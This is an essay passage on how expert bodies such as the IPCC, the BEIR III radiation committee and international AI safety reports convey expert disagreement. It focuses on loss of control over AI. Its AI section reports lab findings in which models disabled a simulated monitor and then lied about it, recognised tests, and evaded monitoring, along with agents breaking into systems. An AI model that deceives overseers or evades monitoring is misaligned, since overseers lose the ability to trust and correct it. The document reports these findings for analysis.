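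Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned author teams that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts, so that no one's estimate is influenced by what the others think. They also advised teams to decide early which questions need a single collective judgement and which need a description of several views.

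### Climate sensitivity in 2013 and 2021

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. In 2007 the IPCC judged it likely to be between 2 and 4.5°C, with a best estimate of about 3°C. In 2013 it widened the likely range to 1.5–4.5°C and gave no best estimate. The reason, according to a footnote in the Summary for Policymakers, was a "lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies".

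The conflict was mostly between methods. Several estimates based on the warming that thermometers had recorded since the nineteenth century were around 2°C, while climate models averaged a little over 3°C. Evidence from ancient climates was too imprecise to settle the matter.

A careful reader could still tell from the scales in the 2013 report that there was more certainty about the lowest possible values than about the highest. The report expressed high confidence in the likely range and in the judgement that a value below 1°C was extremely unlikely. It called a value above 6°C very unlikely, but with only medium confidence.

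In 2021 the IPCC again gave a best estimate of climate sensitivity, 3°C. It narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. By then researchers had a good explanation for the low estimates. Parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean had warmed slowly, and this pattern had favoured low clouds that reflect sunlight. Those regions should eventually catch up, so the historical record had made the climate look less sensitive than it is. Researchers also better understood how clouds respond to warming and had better ways of combining the lines of evidence. Some of the newest climate models simulated so much warming that the IPCC did not use the models' spread to set the range.

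This is probably about as well as calibrated language can handle a disagreement. The authors admitted in 2013 that the evidence conflicted, and their successors gave a best estimate once they could explain the conflict. But the admission was in a footnote, which did not explain which methods gave which values. A minister who saw "1.5 to 4.5°C" might well have taken the midpoint, 3°C, as the scientists' best estimate, although they had refused to give one. (The minister would have turned out to be right.)

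### Problems with the scales

Confidence and likelihood are hard to tell apart, even for the people who use them. "Very likely" in the sea ice finding could mean that the authors, all things considered, think there is at least a 90% chance that the ice has shrunk in every month. It could also mean that a particular statistical analysis gave that probability and the authors judged separately how much to trust the analysis.

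Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, interviewed 14 authors and officials who had worked on the IPCC's 2019 reports on land and on the oceans and ice. Most treated likelihood as the output of an analysis, but one thought that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust. The difference between confidence and likelihood hardly matters for sea ice, which satellites measure well. It matters more for a projection of glaciers a century from now, because even a crude model can produce a 95% probability. One team gave its glacier projections "medium confidence" and no likelihood term because the models were fairly simple, though a member admitted that the team had not done so consistently.

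Authors also apply the scales unevenly. Janzwood counted the terms in three IPCC reports from 2018 and 2019. In the report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms. That chapter also had 42% of the report's authors with experience in Working Group I, whose members are used to working with models and probabilities. The number of likelihood terms in the chapter may partly reflect its authors' habits and the kind of studies they assessed, though a reader might assume that scientists understood its subject better. Some authors told Janzwood that their teams had added uncertainty terms only after writing most of the text.

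The summaries use more of this language than they once did, rising from an average of 4.3 uncertainty terms a page in 2007 to about 11 in the two from 2019. Levels of confidence made up 79% of the terms in the summary of the 1.5°C report and over 90% in the two from 2019. Separate ratings of evidence and agreement are still common in the chapters, but they have almost disappeared from the summaries, and the summary of the 1.5°C report has none.

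When a summary gives only a confidence level, readers can't tell whether experts disagree. Suppose only four studies exist on the future of a certain fishery and all four predict decline, so the evidence is limited but agreement is high. Suppose also that 40 good studies of how a warmer climate affects migration contradict each other, so the evidence is plentiful but agreement is low. Authors could reasonably assign medium confidence to both findings. Someone who read only the summary would see the same rating for each, and would have to read the chapters to learn that researchers have barely studied the fishery and openly disagree about migration.

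Authors also tend to leave low-confidence findings out of the summary, because space is short and they expect governments to object to them. One author imagined delegates saying, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." Busy officials can reasonably want that, but leaving these findings out can make the summary seem more certain than the chapters behind it, even if every confidence grade in it is correct.

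Another difficulty is that "agreement" has at least two meanings. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for "the degree of agreement" without specifying who or what has to agree. In background papers for an IPCC workshop (*Background material*, 2026), Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues describe it as agreement in the literature. O'Reilly describes it as agreement among experts about the evidence. The two can differ, for example when a dozen studies agree because they all use the same dataset, but half the specialists in the field distrust it. The 2013 footnote on climate sensitivity was about lines of evidence and studies, so readers could not tell from it whether the authors were divided, or how many were on each side.

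The IPCC's calibrated terms were meant to help readers, but government delegates also use them as grounds for disputing the wording of summaries. At the online session that approved the 2021 summary on the physical science, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "dominant", saying it was not calibrated language. It also objected to "unequivocally", and accepted it only after a compromise over which parts of the climate system the word covered. Germany's delegates asked why the authors had called it "virtually certain" that land would go on warming more than the ocean surface, when they could have stated it as a fact. O'Reilly suspects that authors now use more confidence terms partly because they expect such questions.

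### Has the IPCC revised its guidance?

The IPCC used the 2010 note for its 2013 and 2021 assessments and seems to be using it again. Skea and colleagues, whose paper the IPCC has not endorsed, still cite the note as the basis for the IPCC's confidence statements. The IPCC's more general principles and procedures are due for review, but there is no sign of a new note. The IPCC scheduled the expert review of Working Group I's first draft to end in early October 2026, so a revision after that would come rather late for this cycle.

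Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) want to tighten the rules. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, they argue that confidence statements often come from expert judgement when they should come from a repeatable process. The group includes Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note. They propose an updated framework for quantitative studies of policies that governments have already tried, such as research on whether a carbon tax cut emissions. Authors would base their confidence on systematic reviews, which use a published method to find and appraise all the studies on a question. Where no such review exists, the proposal offers intermediate steps.

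In an earlier version of *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx complained that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in health research. GRADE, the approach they adapt, is a system for judging medical evidence. Reviewers look for specific weaknesses, such as a high risk of bias in the studies, conflicting results, and journals' tendency to publish only positive findings.

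Systematic reviews would make a rating much easier for outsiders to check. At present outsiders can read the authors' account of how they reached it, but Skea and colleagues write that ratings can also draw on expert knowledge "that may not yet be published", which readers can't examine. They also note that the number of new climate studies each year now rivals the whole literature that the IPCC assessed in its first four cycles. Authors can't weigh all those studies one by one, so they will need other people's reviews in any case. Systematic reviews would probably have helped less with climate sensitivity, where the problem was to explain why different methods gave different answers.

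### Dissent at the National Academies

The National Academies have no comparable vocabulary that every committee must use. They put more weight on getting the members to agree, and the whole committee must approve the text.

A member who disagrees with the consensus has a right to issue a dissenting opinion. This rule appears in the Academies' own booklets from around 2005, which the Environmental Protection Agency reprinted in the EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016). ("NRC" is the National Research Council, through which the Academies carried out most of their studies.)

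The preface to the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980) explains that dissent statements do not go through the normal review, that neither the committee nor the staff may change them, and that the institution takes no responsibility for their contents. These rules prevent colleagues from weakening a dissenter's objections. But they also mean that readers have to compare a main text reviewed by outside experts with an unreviewed dissent, where a mistake in describing a study is published uncorrected.

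Dissents seem to be rare, although nobody appears to have published a count. The booklets state that the Academies produce 200 to 300 reports a year and present consensus as the normal result. Members also have good reasons to avoid a public split. They can lose goodwill by dissenting, and colleagues may soften a sentence to prevent a dissent.

### The 1980 report on low-dose radiation

In autumn 1976 the EPA asked the Academy for up-to-date information on how low levels of radiation affect people, a subject the Academy had last reviewed in 1972. The new report came from its Committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiations and is usually known as BEIR III. It mattered to regulators, who had to decide how much exposure to allow. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996), the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy had moved slowly during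 the 1960s towards endorsing a linear model with no threshold, in which risk rises in proportion to dose and even the smallest dose carries some risk.

Scientists knew a fair amount about the effects of high doses of radiation, largely from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, but had little reliable information on the low doses that ordinary people might receive. About a fifth of people die of cancer anyway, so a few extra deaths in a large population are almost impossible to detect. The committee had to estimate the risk at low doses by extending a curve down from the high-dose data, and its members disagreed about the shape of the curve.

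There were three competing models. In the linear model, the risk is proportional to the dose, so a hundredth of the dose carries a hundredth of the risk. In the pure quadratic model, the risk is proportional to the square of the dose, so a hundredth of the dose carries only a ten-thousandth of the risk. This would make sense if cells could repair a single injury and harm came only when two injuries combined. The linear-quadratic model adds the two effects.

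A hypothetical example shows how much the predicted number of cancer deaths at a low dose depends on the choice of model. Suppose that 100,000 people each receive 100 rem, a large dose, and that 1,000 of them die of cancer as a result. (An average American receives about 1 rem from natural sources in three years.) All three models can fit that result. The table shows how many deaths each model would predict if the same people each received 1 rem instead, assuming that the two parts of the linear-quadratic model contribute equally at 100 rem.

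| Model | Risk at dose D | Extra deaths at 100 rem | Extra deaths at 1 rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | aD | 1,000 | 10 |
| Linear-quadratic | aD + bD² | 1,000 | About 5 |
| Pure quadratic | bD² | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Experts who agreed completely about the high-dose data could therefore disagree a hundredfold about the risk to the public.

#### How the committee split

The Academy first released the report in May 1979, a few weeks after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The committee's chairman, the epidemiologist Edward Radford, presented its findings, which relied on the linear model. Harald Rossi, a radiation researcher at Columbia University who was also on the committee, then responded with a minority report that used the quadratic model and estimated a considerably lower risk. He said that other members were starting to agree with him.

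The Academy stopped distributing the report when it learned that a significant number of members thought the section on cancer did not reflect the range of opinion on the committee. Seven members, not including Radford or Rossi, rewrote the disputed material, with Jacob Fabrikant leading the discussions. In *The BEIR-III Report and Its Implications for Radiation Protection and Public Health*, a talk to radiation-protection specialists, Fabrikant connected the dispute to what scientists did and did not know about low-level radiation.

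The final version came out in July 1980. Many members now preferred the linear-quadratic model, while others still thought that one of the simpler models fitted better. The report included estimates from all three. Rossi and the committee's chairman, Radford, refused to endorse it and wrote dissent statements, Rossi for the pure quadratic model and Radford for the linear one.

Philip Handler, the Academy's president, described all this openly in his covering letter to the EPA. He wrote that the delay had been necessary to avoid "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists". He also advised the agency that, of the three sets of estimates, society could use those from the linear model if it wanted to be cautious, or those from the linear-quadratic model if it wanted the scientists' best judgement. He added that there might be other reasons, which he did not specify, to use the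 pure quadratic model.

This advice was useful because it separated the scientific question from the question of how much risk to accept. But it was not quite neutral. It presented the linear model as the cautious choice, whereas Radford presumably backed it because he thought it was correct. It also labelled the middle position best judgement, although the committee had not agreed on it.

#### What a lay reader could learn

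A reader who knew no radiobiology could learn from the National Research Council's letter and preface to the 1980 report that experts disagreed about how to estimate the effects of low doses from those of high doses, and that the existing data could not settle the matter. The reader could also find out who held the two extreme views and look up their careers and interests, as Goldman recommends to a novice faced with two experts.

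Handler did not say in his letter how many members supported each model, only that "many" preferred the linear-quadratic model and "others" did not. Counting the dissents would have been misleading, because only two members signed one, but the letter implies that others leaned towards Radford's model or Rossi's and accepted the report because they thought it treated their view fairly.

The change in the numbers would also have been hard for a layperson to interpret. The 1972 report had estimated that exposing a million people to 1 rem each would cause between 115 and 621 cancer deaths. The figures usually quoted from the 1980 report are 67 to 226. A reader could easily have concluded that new evidence had shown radiation to be safer, when much of the drop probably came from choosing a different curve.

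In 2006 BEIR VII, a later committee in the same series, supported a linear model for solid cancers and a linear-quadratic model for leukaemia. Someone in 1980 who chose the middle position for every cancer because it was in the middle would have been further from BEIR VII's view of most cancers than someone who believed Radford.

### A grade or a signature

The IPCC's scales could not have conveyed the dispute in BEIR III nearly as well. Under the 2010 note, BEIR III might have labelled its finding on low doses "limited evidence, low agreement" and assigned it no confidence level. That would have been accurate, but readers would not have known that the experts were as much as a hundredfold apart, or why. IPCC authors could have explained this in the chapter, as their procedures require for serious competing views, but few laypeople would have read that far.

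A signed dissent might also have improved the 2013 report's treatment of climate sensitivity. Suppose one author had signed a statement arguing for about 2°C, based on the historical record, and another had signed one arguing for 3°C or more, based on the models. Readers would have known which method supported which number, and in 2021 they could have checked whose reasoning had held up better. Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about experts, and nobody can build an expert's track record from unsigned opinions.

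Dissents have drawbacks that grades do not. They draw attention to the people willing to write them, who may be unusually confident or stubborn rather than unusually well informed. Two dissents on opposite sides can make a question look evenly balanced when it isn't, and a single dissent can look like a fringe view even if a third of the committee quietly agrees with it. Dissents would also be unworkable for most of what the IPCC does, because its reports contain thousands of graded findings by hundreds of authors, and readers can take in a grade at a glance.

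Unlike dissents, grades make it easy to compare findings within a report. A reader of the 2013 summary could see that its authors were surer about the lower limit of climate sensitivity than the upper one. But a grade is a collective judgement, so it doesn't record the views of those who thought it too high or too low.

The private estimates that Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested could supply some of what both methods leave out. If every member of the 1980 committee had written down an estimate of the risk of 1 rem, and the Academy had published the estimates without names, readers would have seen how many were close to Radford's, how many were close to Rossi's and how many fell in between. Members could have made their disagreement visible without refusing to endorse the report. The 2010 note recommends such estimates only as a possible aid to discussion within author teams, and it does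 not recommend publishing them.

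## What do the AI reports do when experts disagree deeply?

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both have to cover questions on which experts disagree at least as much as the radiation researchers did in 1980. Neither grades its findings on loss of control as the IPCC would. The International AI Safety Report describes the competing opinions in ordinary prose, with phrases such as "some experts" and "others". The UN panel sometimes does this too, and sometimes leaves the disagreement out.

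Much of the dispute between Hinton and LeCun concerns loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Four reports covered this scenario between May 2024 and July 2026 and described expert opinion quite differently.

### Loss of control in four reports

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) recorded broad agreement that the AI systems of the time posed no significant risk of loss of control because their abilities were too limited. It found that experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. According to the report, this disagreement was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood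 of loss of control or for predicting when AI would acquire the relevant abilities.

The interim report also included some of the argument, in terms a layperson can follow. Researchers had built mathematical models of idealised agents pursuing a goal, and found that many would gather resources and avoid being switched off because this helped them reach it. But most of the models gave the agent a random goal, whereas real developers have a lot of influence over what their systems aim at. Bengio's team concluded that it was unclear how well the findings applied to real systems.

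In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues kept the three opinions and described a "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quoted that sentence a few months later and added that experts had no consensus on how likely loss of control was.

By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described two expert opinions instead of three. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others view it as "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it could be so severe. This summary has no separate category for experts who think loss of control is likely. The second group could include both someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60%, so a reader can't tell that anyone holds the stronger view.

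In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stated that the risk of losing control of one or more AI systems "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current methods of oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. It recorded no division of opinion on this and mentioned no experts who find the danger implausible. It also did not repeat the earlier finding that current systems lack the necessary capabilities.

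| Report | What it treats as agreed or established | Opinions it records on future loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Current systems pose no significant risk | Implausible; likely; unlikely but severe |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Current systems lack the capabilities | Largely the same three |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Current systems show early signs of the capabilities, but not enough of them | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention |
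| UN panel, July 2026 | The risk grows as systems gain freedom to act, and oversight is inadequate | None |

LeCun was clearly still a sceptic in July 2026, though a reader who compared the year's two reports might conclude that the sceptics had given up since February. Some of the difference between the reports probably comes from their wording. Bengio's team wrote about a loss of control that people could hardly ever reverse, whereas the UN panel wrote more loosely about losing control of "one or more AI agents". LeCun could accept that an agent may escape from a badly designed sandbox and still not fear extinction.

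The UN panel was also covering seven very broad areas in a short report. But its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and it did so on other subjects. On elections, for example, it noted that some experts blame AI for interference in recent votes and others contest this. Near the end, it gave examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and AI's supply chain, but not loss of control. It seems unlikely that 40 experts from every region were more confident about loss of control than about the supply chain, and if they were, they should have explained why.

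Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made a similar complaint a week after the report's publication, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They called the result a "smoothed broad consensus". They argued that disagreement among 40 people from different disciplines is normal, and that a scientific panel is valuable largely because it can make such disagreement visible.

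### Three questions inside the dispute

The February 2026 edition records fewer opinions than its predecessors, but it better explains why experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and how people will deploy them. People would lose control of a system only if it had the ability, the tendency and the opportunity.

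The relevant abilities include deceiving monitors, carrying out long plans without help and surviving attempts to shut the system down. When researchers told models in laboratory tests to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. At the time of writing, though, AI agents lost track of longer tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

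A harmful tendency could come from a person deliberately directing a system to escape control, or from training that goes wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This error was harmless, but experts disagree about whether errors like it will become dangerous in more capable systems.

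A system's opportunity depends on what people connect it to and permit it to do. A customer-service chatbot has little chance to copy itself elsewhere, but an agent with access to cloud computing has much more.

This breakdown makes the argument about the Hugging Face break-in easier to follow. Hinton and LeCun both accept that OpenAI's agents got in, so they have little to dispute about ability in this case. LeCun's claim that the agents did what their makers had asked is about tendency, as is Hinton's fear that a system may develop subgoals of its own. LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes is about opportunity. A layperson still can't settle the matter, but can see what evidence would help, such as a full record of the agents' instructions and what they did next.

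The breakdown also shows that sceptics hold different views. According to Bengio and colleagues, some argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Suppose that three experts, Dana, Eric and Fay, each estimate the chance of each of the three conditions, assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying an expert's three estimates gives that expert's estimate of the chance of losing control.

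| Expert | AI gains the abilities | It tends to use them against people | Deployment and monitoring let it succeed | Chance of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Eric | 1% | 50% | 25% | About 0.1% |
| Fay | 80% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

Eric and Fay would both call loss of control implausible. If AI systems clearly acquired all the relevant abilities, Eric's estimate should rise about a hundredfold, to 12.5%, because his only reason for confidence was that he thought those abilities out of reach. Fay's estimate should hardly change. She would change her mind if AI systems repeatedly got past good monitoring, but that evidence would matter much less to Eric while he still thought the abilities out of reach. A reader who knows only that "some experts" find the scenario implausible can't tell how new evidence should change those experts' views, or whether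 it has.

### What the breakdown leaves out

Bengio and colleagues do not say how many experts hold each view. They cite six works for the opinion that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the opinion that they are not, but these counts do not show how many experts are on each side, because one person can write several papers and most researchers have written none on the subject. The works appear in the text only as reference numbers. In the section, Bengio and colleagues name no sceptics, and the only people they name as having raised the concern are Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three computing pioneers who are no longer alive.

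The interim report's one rough measure of expert opinion was a statement, signed by several hundred AI researchers, calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. But nobody had collected signatures from those who disagreed, and a person could sign while thinking extinction very unlikely. The statement also did not explicitly mention loss of control, as Bengio's team pointed out.

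The team didn't settle the question by counting how many experts held each view because, it wrote, expert opinion can offer some guidance where research is scarce, but "it cannot replace research". That is a good reason not to treat a majority as proof, but a weaker reason for leaving the numbers out. A layperson who can't assess the research has to rely on expert opinion anyway, and a 95 to 5 split is much more informative than an even one.

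The section on loss of control also gives no probabilities and uses no fixed scale of confidence, so "implausible" might mean one in a hundred or one in a million. It isn't always clear which event a probability would refer to, either. An expert might expect people to lose control of some AI systems without expecting a disaster. The interim report compared this to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. A reader would need one estimate of the chance of losing control and another of the chance that losing control would lead to catastrophe.

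Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to adopt calibrated language, so that readers can see how strong the evidence is behind each position. This would add little on the overall question of losing control, whose likelihood an IPCC author might rate as "limited evidence, low agreement". That rating is less useful than the three-part breakdown. Calibrated language would help more with the smaller findings. Several teams have shown that models can recognise when someone is testing them, while the claim that future systems will resist control outside the laboratory depends largely on extrapolation. Grading the evidence would make it obvious that readers should not give both the same weight.

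The biggest omission is probably the argument between the two sides. Goldman thought that a novice could learn something by watching which expert keeps answering the other's points. The 2026 section gives the sceptics' reasons in a single sentence, with no direct reply. Later in the section, Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify tests as tests, and that penalising models for evading oversight can lead them to evade monitoring instead. This partly answers those who trust monitoring, but the section does not connect it with the sceptics' argument. Bengio and colleagues also report that models which misbehave in the laboratory usually fail in basic ways or get caught, which a sceptic could take as a sign that monitoring works. A lay reader has to piece the debate together from these findings.

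### How the reports treat the dispute about jobs

Economists disagree about AI almost as much as computer scientists do, but the reports handle the economists' disagreement better. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that some economists expect AI to have little effect on total employment, while others think it could greatly reduce both jobs and wages if it comes to outperform people at nearly every task. They explained that the economists disagree largely about whether AI will reach that level and whether the economy will create new kinds of work.

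Two economists could therefore appear on opposite sides while agreeing about economics. Both may think that machines able to do everything would ruin wages, but one thinks nobody will build them and the other expects someone to build them soon. The report also says that the milder forecast is more likely if AI stays good at only some tasks, improves gradually and spreads slowly through workplaces, because workers and governments would have more time to adjust.

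Researchers have already measured some of AI's effects on work. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and total employment. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT appeared, while another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. These results give readers some evidence to check each side's claims against, although they don't show what will happen by 2040. Nobody can collect comparable statistics on permanent loss of control over AI, because it has not happened.

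In the 2024 interim report, Bengio's team even indicated how common one opinion was, describing scenarios in which automation causes demand for labour to collapse as "relatively fringe" among economists. They made no such judgement about any opinion on loss of control. The 2026 section on jobs omits the remark and refers to the pessimists only as "others". Perhaps more economists had come to share the pessimists' view, or perhaps the writers no longer felt able to judge. A reader of the later edition could easily assume that the two groups are about the same size.

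### Scenarios, forecasts and a survey

The February 2026 edition included two new ways of showing how widely opinions on AI's capabilities vary. The OECD developed four scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Bengio and colleagues explain that a shortage of data or energy might slow progress, for instance, and that AI systems that speed up AI research might accelerate it.

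A scenario describes what might happen, but not how likely it is. This lets people who disagree about the future discuss the same set of possibilities, and a minister can ask whether a policy would work in all four scenarios. But readers may treat the four as equally likely, or pick one in the middle because it looks moderate.

The edition also includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. A forecaster has to predict something that others can check, such as a score on a named test by a given date. Researchers can then report the median, or middle estimate, and how far the others are from it. Forecasts like these also build the track records that Goldman hoped novices could use.

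Both additions are directly relevant to only the first of the three questions about loss of control. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would show Eric whether he was wrong, but they would do little to settle Fay's disagreement with Dana about whether people can monitor very capable systems.

On the economy, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported the range of estimates more fully. The most cautious estimate it cites is that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. In the middle estimates, total output is 5% to 7% higher after a decade. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and workers' share of national income drops from around 60% towards zero.

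The panel presented these alongside a recent survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Participants estimated US productivity growth up to 2030, both in general and assuming rapid AI progress. The economists' median was about 1.2% a year, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% with rapid progress. The panel does not give the number of participants or the range of their answers, so readers cannot tell how far apart the economists were.

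The panel's text also describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity, while its footnote describes the same figure as productivity growth. The two are very different, because productivity would grow somewhat without AI. If the footnote is right, readers can't compare the survey directly with the estimate of less than 1% over ten years. A layperson would be very unlikely to notice the discrepancy.

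The survey's most useful result, reported in that footnote, is that most of the disagreement among the experts was about what would happen within a given scenario, and little of it came from differences between the scenarios. Most of the dispute would therefore remain even if everyone agreed on how fast AI will advance. Suppose, for example, that with slow AI progress half the experts predict growth of 0% and half predict 2%, and that with rapid progress half predict 1% and half predict 3%. The average prediction rises by only one percentage point between the scenarios, from 1% to 2%, while experts who imagine the same scenario are two points apart. If the scenarios are equally likely, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 80% of the variance, a standard measure of spread, and the difference between scenarios accounts for 20%.

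So the main disagreement about the economy is over how labour markets will absorb AI, which was not obvious from the list of forecasts. The section on loss of control has nothing equivalent, since Bengio and colleagues name three sources of disagreement but don't say which matters most. A survey could find out by asking experts for separate estimates, as in the example of Dana, Eric and Fay. If most sceptics resembled Eric, evidence about capabilities would be very useful, but if most resembled Fay, governments would learn more by testing monitoring methods.

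### Sceptics and worriers among the contributors

Readers who suspect the International AI Safety Report of bias can look at its list of contributors. Narayanan, the sceptic from Princeton, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, have been senior advisers since the interim report. Hinton joined them for the January 2025 edition. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who is known for expecting modest economic gains from AI, has advised on both full editions.

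The presence of Narayanan and Russell among the advisers is some evidence that the descriptions of each side are fair. Narayanan could have told the writers if they had misrepresented the sceptics, and Russell could have done the same for the worriers. A public complaint from either would have embarrassed the project. But a list of advisers doesn't show how much each person read, what they objected to or whether the writers took any notice. It also doesn't show the balance of opinion in the field, because one well-known sceptic and one well-known worrier could come from groups of very different sizes.

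The interim report had a better way of showing dissent, which was to let members of its advisory panel ask to have any remaining disagreement noted on a page called "Differing views". Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and worried readers would conclude that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which could make the report less useful to policymakers. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, and considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

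This was a small version of a dissent statement, with a name attached and a reason that a layperson can understand. The other members may have stayed silent because they were satisfied, or they may have had little time or expertise to contest a long technical report. Only the advisory panel could use the page, so it was not open to Narayanan and Russell. Neither of the later editions lists a similar page in its contents, although the contributors to the January 2025 edition stated that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

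### Complaints about balance

Seoighe thought the interim report too gloomy. In a related objection, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden ask why the UN panel's report gives so much prominence to the most advanced systems and to catastrophic risk, and much less attention to the harms and inequalities that existing AI already causes. They note that these priorities "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They don't doubt the members' integrity, but they object that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether a topic is prominent because it matters most or because of who was on the panel.

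The charge of thin treatment seems a little unfair. The panel's main chapter on the evidence has eight sections, and only one deals mostly with AI agents and the risk of losing control of them. Others cover unequal access to AI, neglected languages, false information and children's rights. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel gave no method for ranking its topics. They are also right that it relies heavily on developers, or people close to them, for evidence of what AI can do, even though it warns that AI companies run most of the safety tests on their own products.

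Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses, so she is not opposed to the idea. She and her colleagues want the panel to publish what counts as consensus, how it treats minority positions and what interests each member has. This information would be useful both to people who thought the panel too relaxed about catastrophe and to people who thought it too alarmed.

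Bengio has warned that one of the reports might understate what AI can do. Work on the first full edition ended in early December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and in a note at the front of the January 2025 edition Bengio cautioned readers that AI had become more capable since the team wrote its assessments of risk. He added that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. This is a rare case of an expert in one of these reports admitting by name that he had been wrong. The admission counts in favour of Bengio's honesty, though the mistake counts slightly against him as a forecaster. He had also underestimated AI, which is not what a reader would expect from someone determined to exaggerate.

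### Should someone try to build a consensus?

One of the report's writers, the Stanford researcher Bommasani, thinks that describing the disagreement is not enough. His paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about what it means. Many researchers produce evidence, and Bommasani, who has worked on all three of Bengio's reports, considers those reports the best available synthesis. But when he wrote the paper, before the UN panel existed, he could find no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy.

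Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading conference for AI research, to take this on. He argues that for a consensus to be legitimate, scientists must form it and other scientists must be able to take part easily. To be credible to outsiders, it must rest on evidence and nobody can have forced the result. NeurIPS is prestigious, and more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. Bengio's team already needs many months and over 100 people to synthesise the evidence, so Bommasani would leave it to that task and have it report whatever consensus emerged elsewhere. He thinks the governments' AI summits are too political. In 2023 the American vice-president came to discuss the full range of AI's dangers, but in 2025 her successor said he had not come to talk about safety.

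Bommasani takes the IPCC as his model. He admires how its authors meet repeatedly, reach agreement by reasoning without voting, and use calibrated language where they can't agree. He does not claim that AI researchers can or should agree about everything, and wants debate and uncertainty to be central to the process.

His distinction is useful because readers could easily mistake a report with contributions from more than 100 experts for a statement of what those experts concluded. His choice of NeurIPS is less convincing for a question like loss of control. Its members know a great deal about how AI systems learn, but they have no special authority on how companies and governments will deploy those systems, which is also part of the dispute. Many of them also work for AI companies or depend on their money. Bommasani acknowledges this conflict of interest and thinks that rules like those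 the conference already uses for reviewing papers can control it. That may be optimistic, since a reviewer can pass a colleague's paper to somebody else, but it is harder to find replacements when a large part of the field has a stake in how governments regulate AI.

There is also a good case for leaving the disagreement as it is. Bengio wrote in his foreword to the interim report that "dissecting these differences" would help policymakers and encourage the research needed to resolve them. Climate scientists had decades of measurements when the IPCC reported their agreement, but AI researchers do not yet have an accepted way to estimate the chance of losing control of AI, and seeking agreement at a conference would not produce one. If experts had met in the middle of 2024 to agree on which tests AI would soon pass, they might well have been wrong, as Bengio was about the test that o3 passed.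 They might also have been slower to give up a position they had signed jointly.

Recording disagreement can become a habit. It is easy to write that experts disagree, and the sentence can stay in edition after edition while the evidence changes. To be useful, a record of disagreement has to show whether any experts have changed their minds and why.

Experts who disagree about an answer can sometimes agree about what to research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the lack of agreement on the likelihood of losing control of AI as a reason to develop better methods of assessing that likelihood. Hinton and LeCun could both support this research, since each presumably expects the results to support his view.

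A conference the size of NeurIPS could also ask a random sample of its members how likely they think it is that AI will gain the relevant abilities, turn them against people and get past human oversight, and then publish the answers. None of the four reports contains such a survey, and it could be done without trying to make anyone agree. The sample would exclude economists and security specialists, and some respondents would have given the subject little thought. But laypeople would have a rough idea of how many AI researchers agree with LeCun, and whether they share his reasons.

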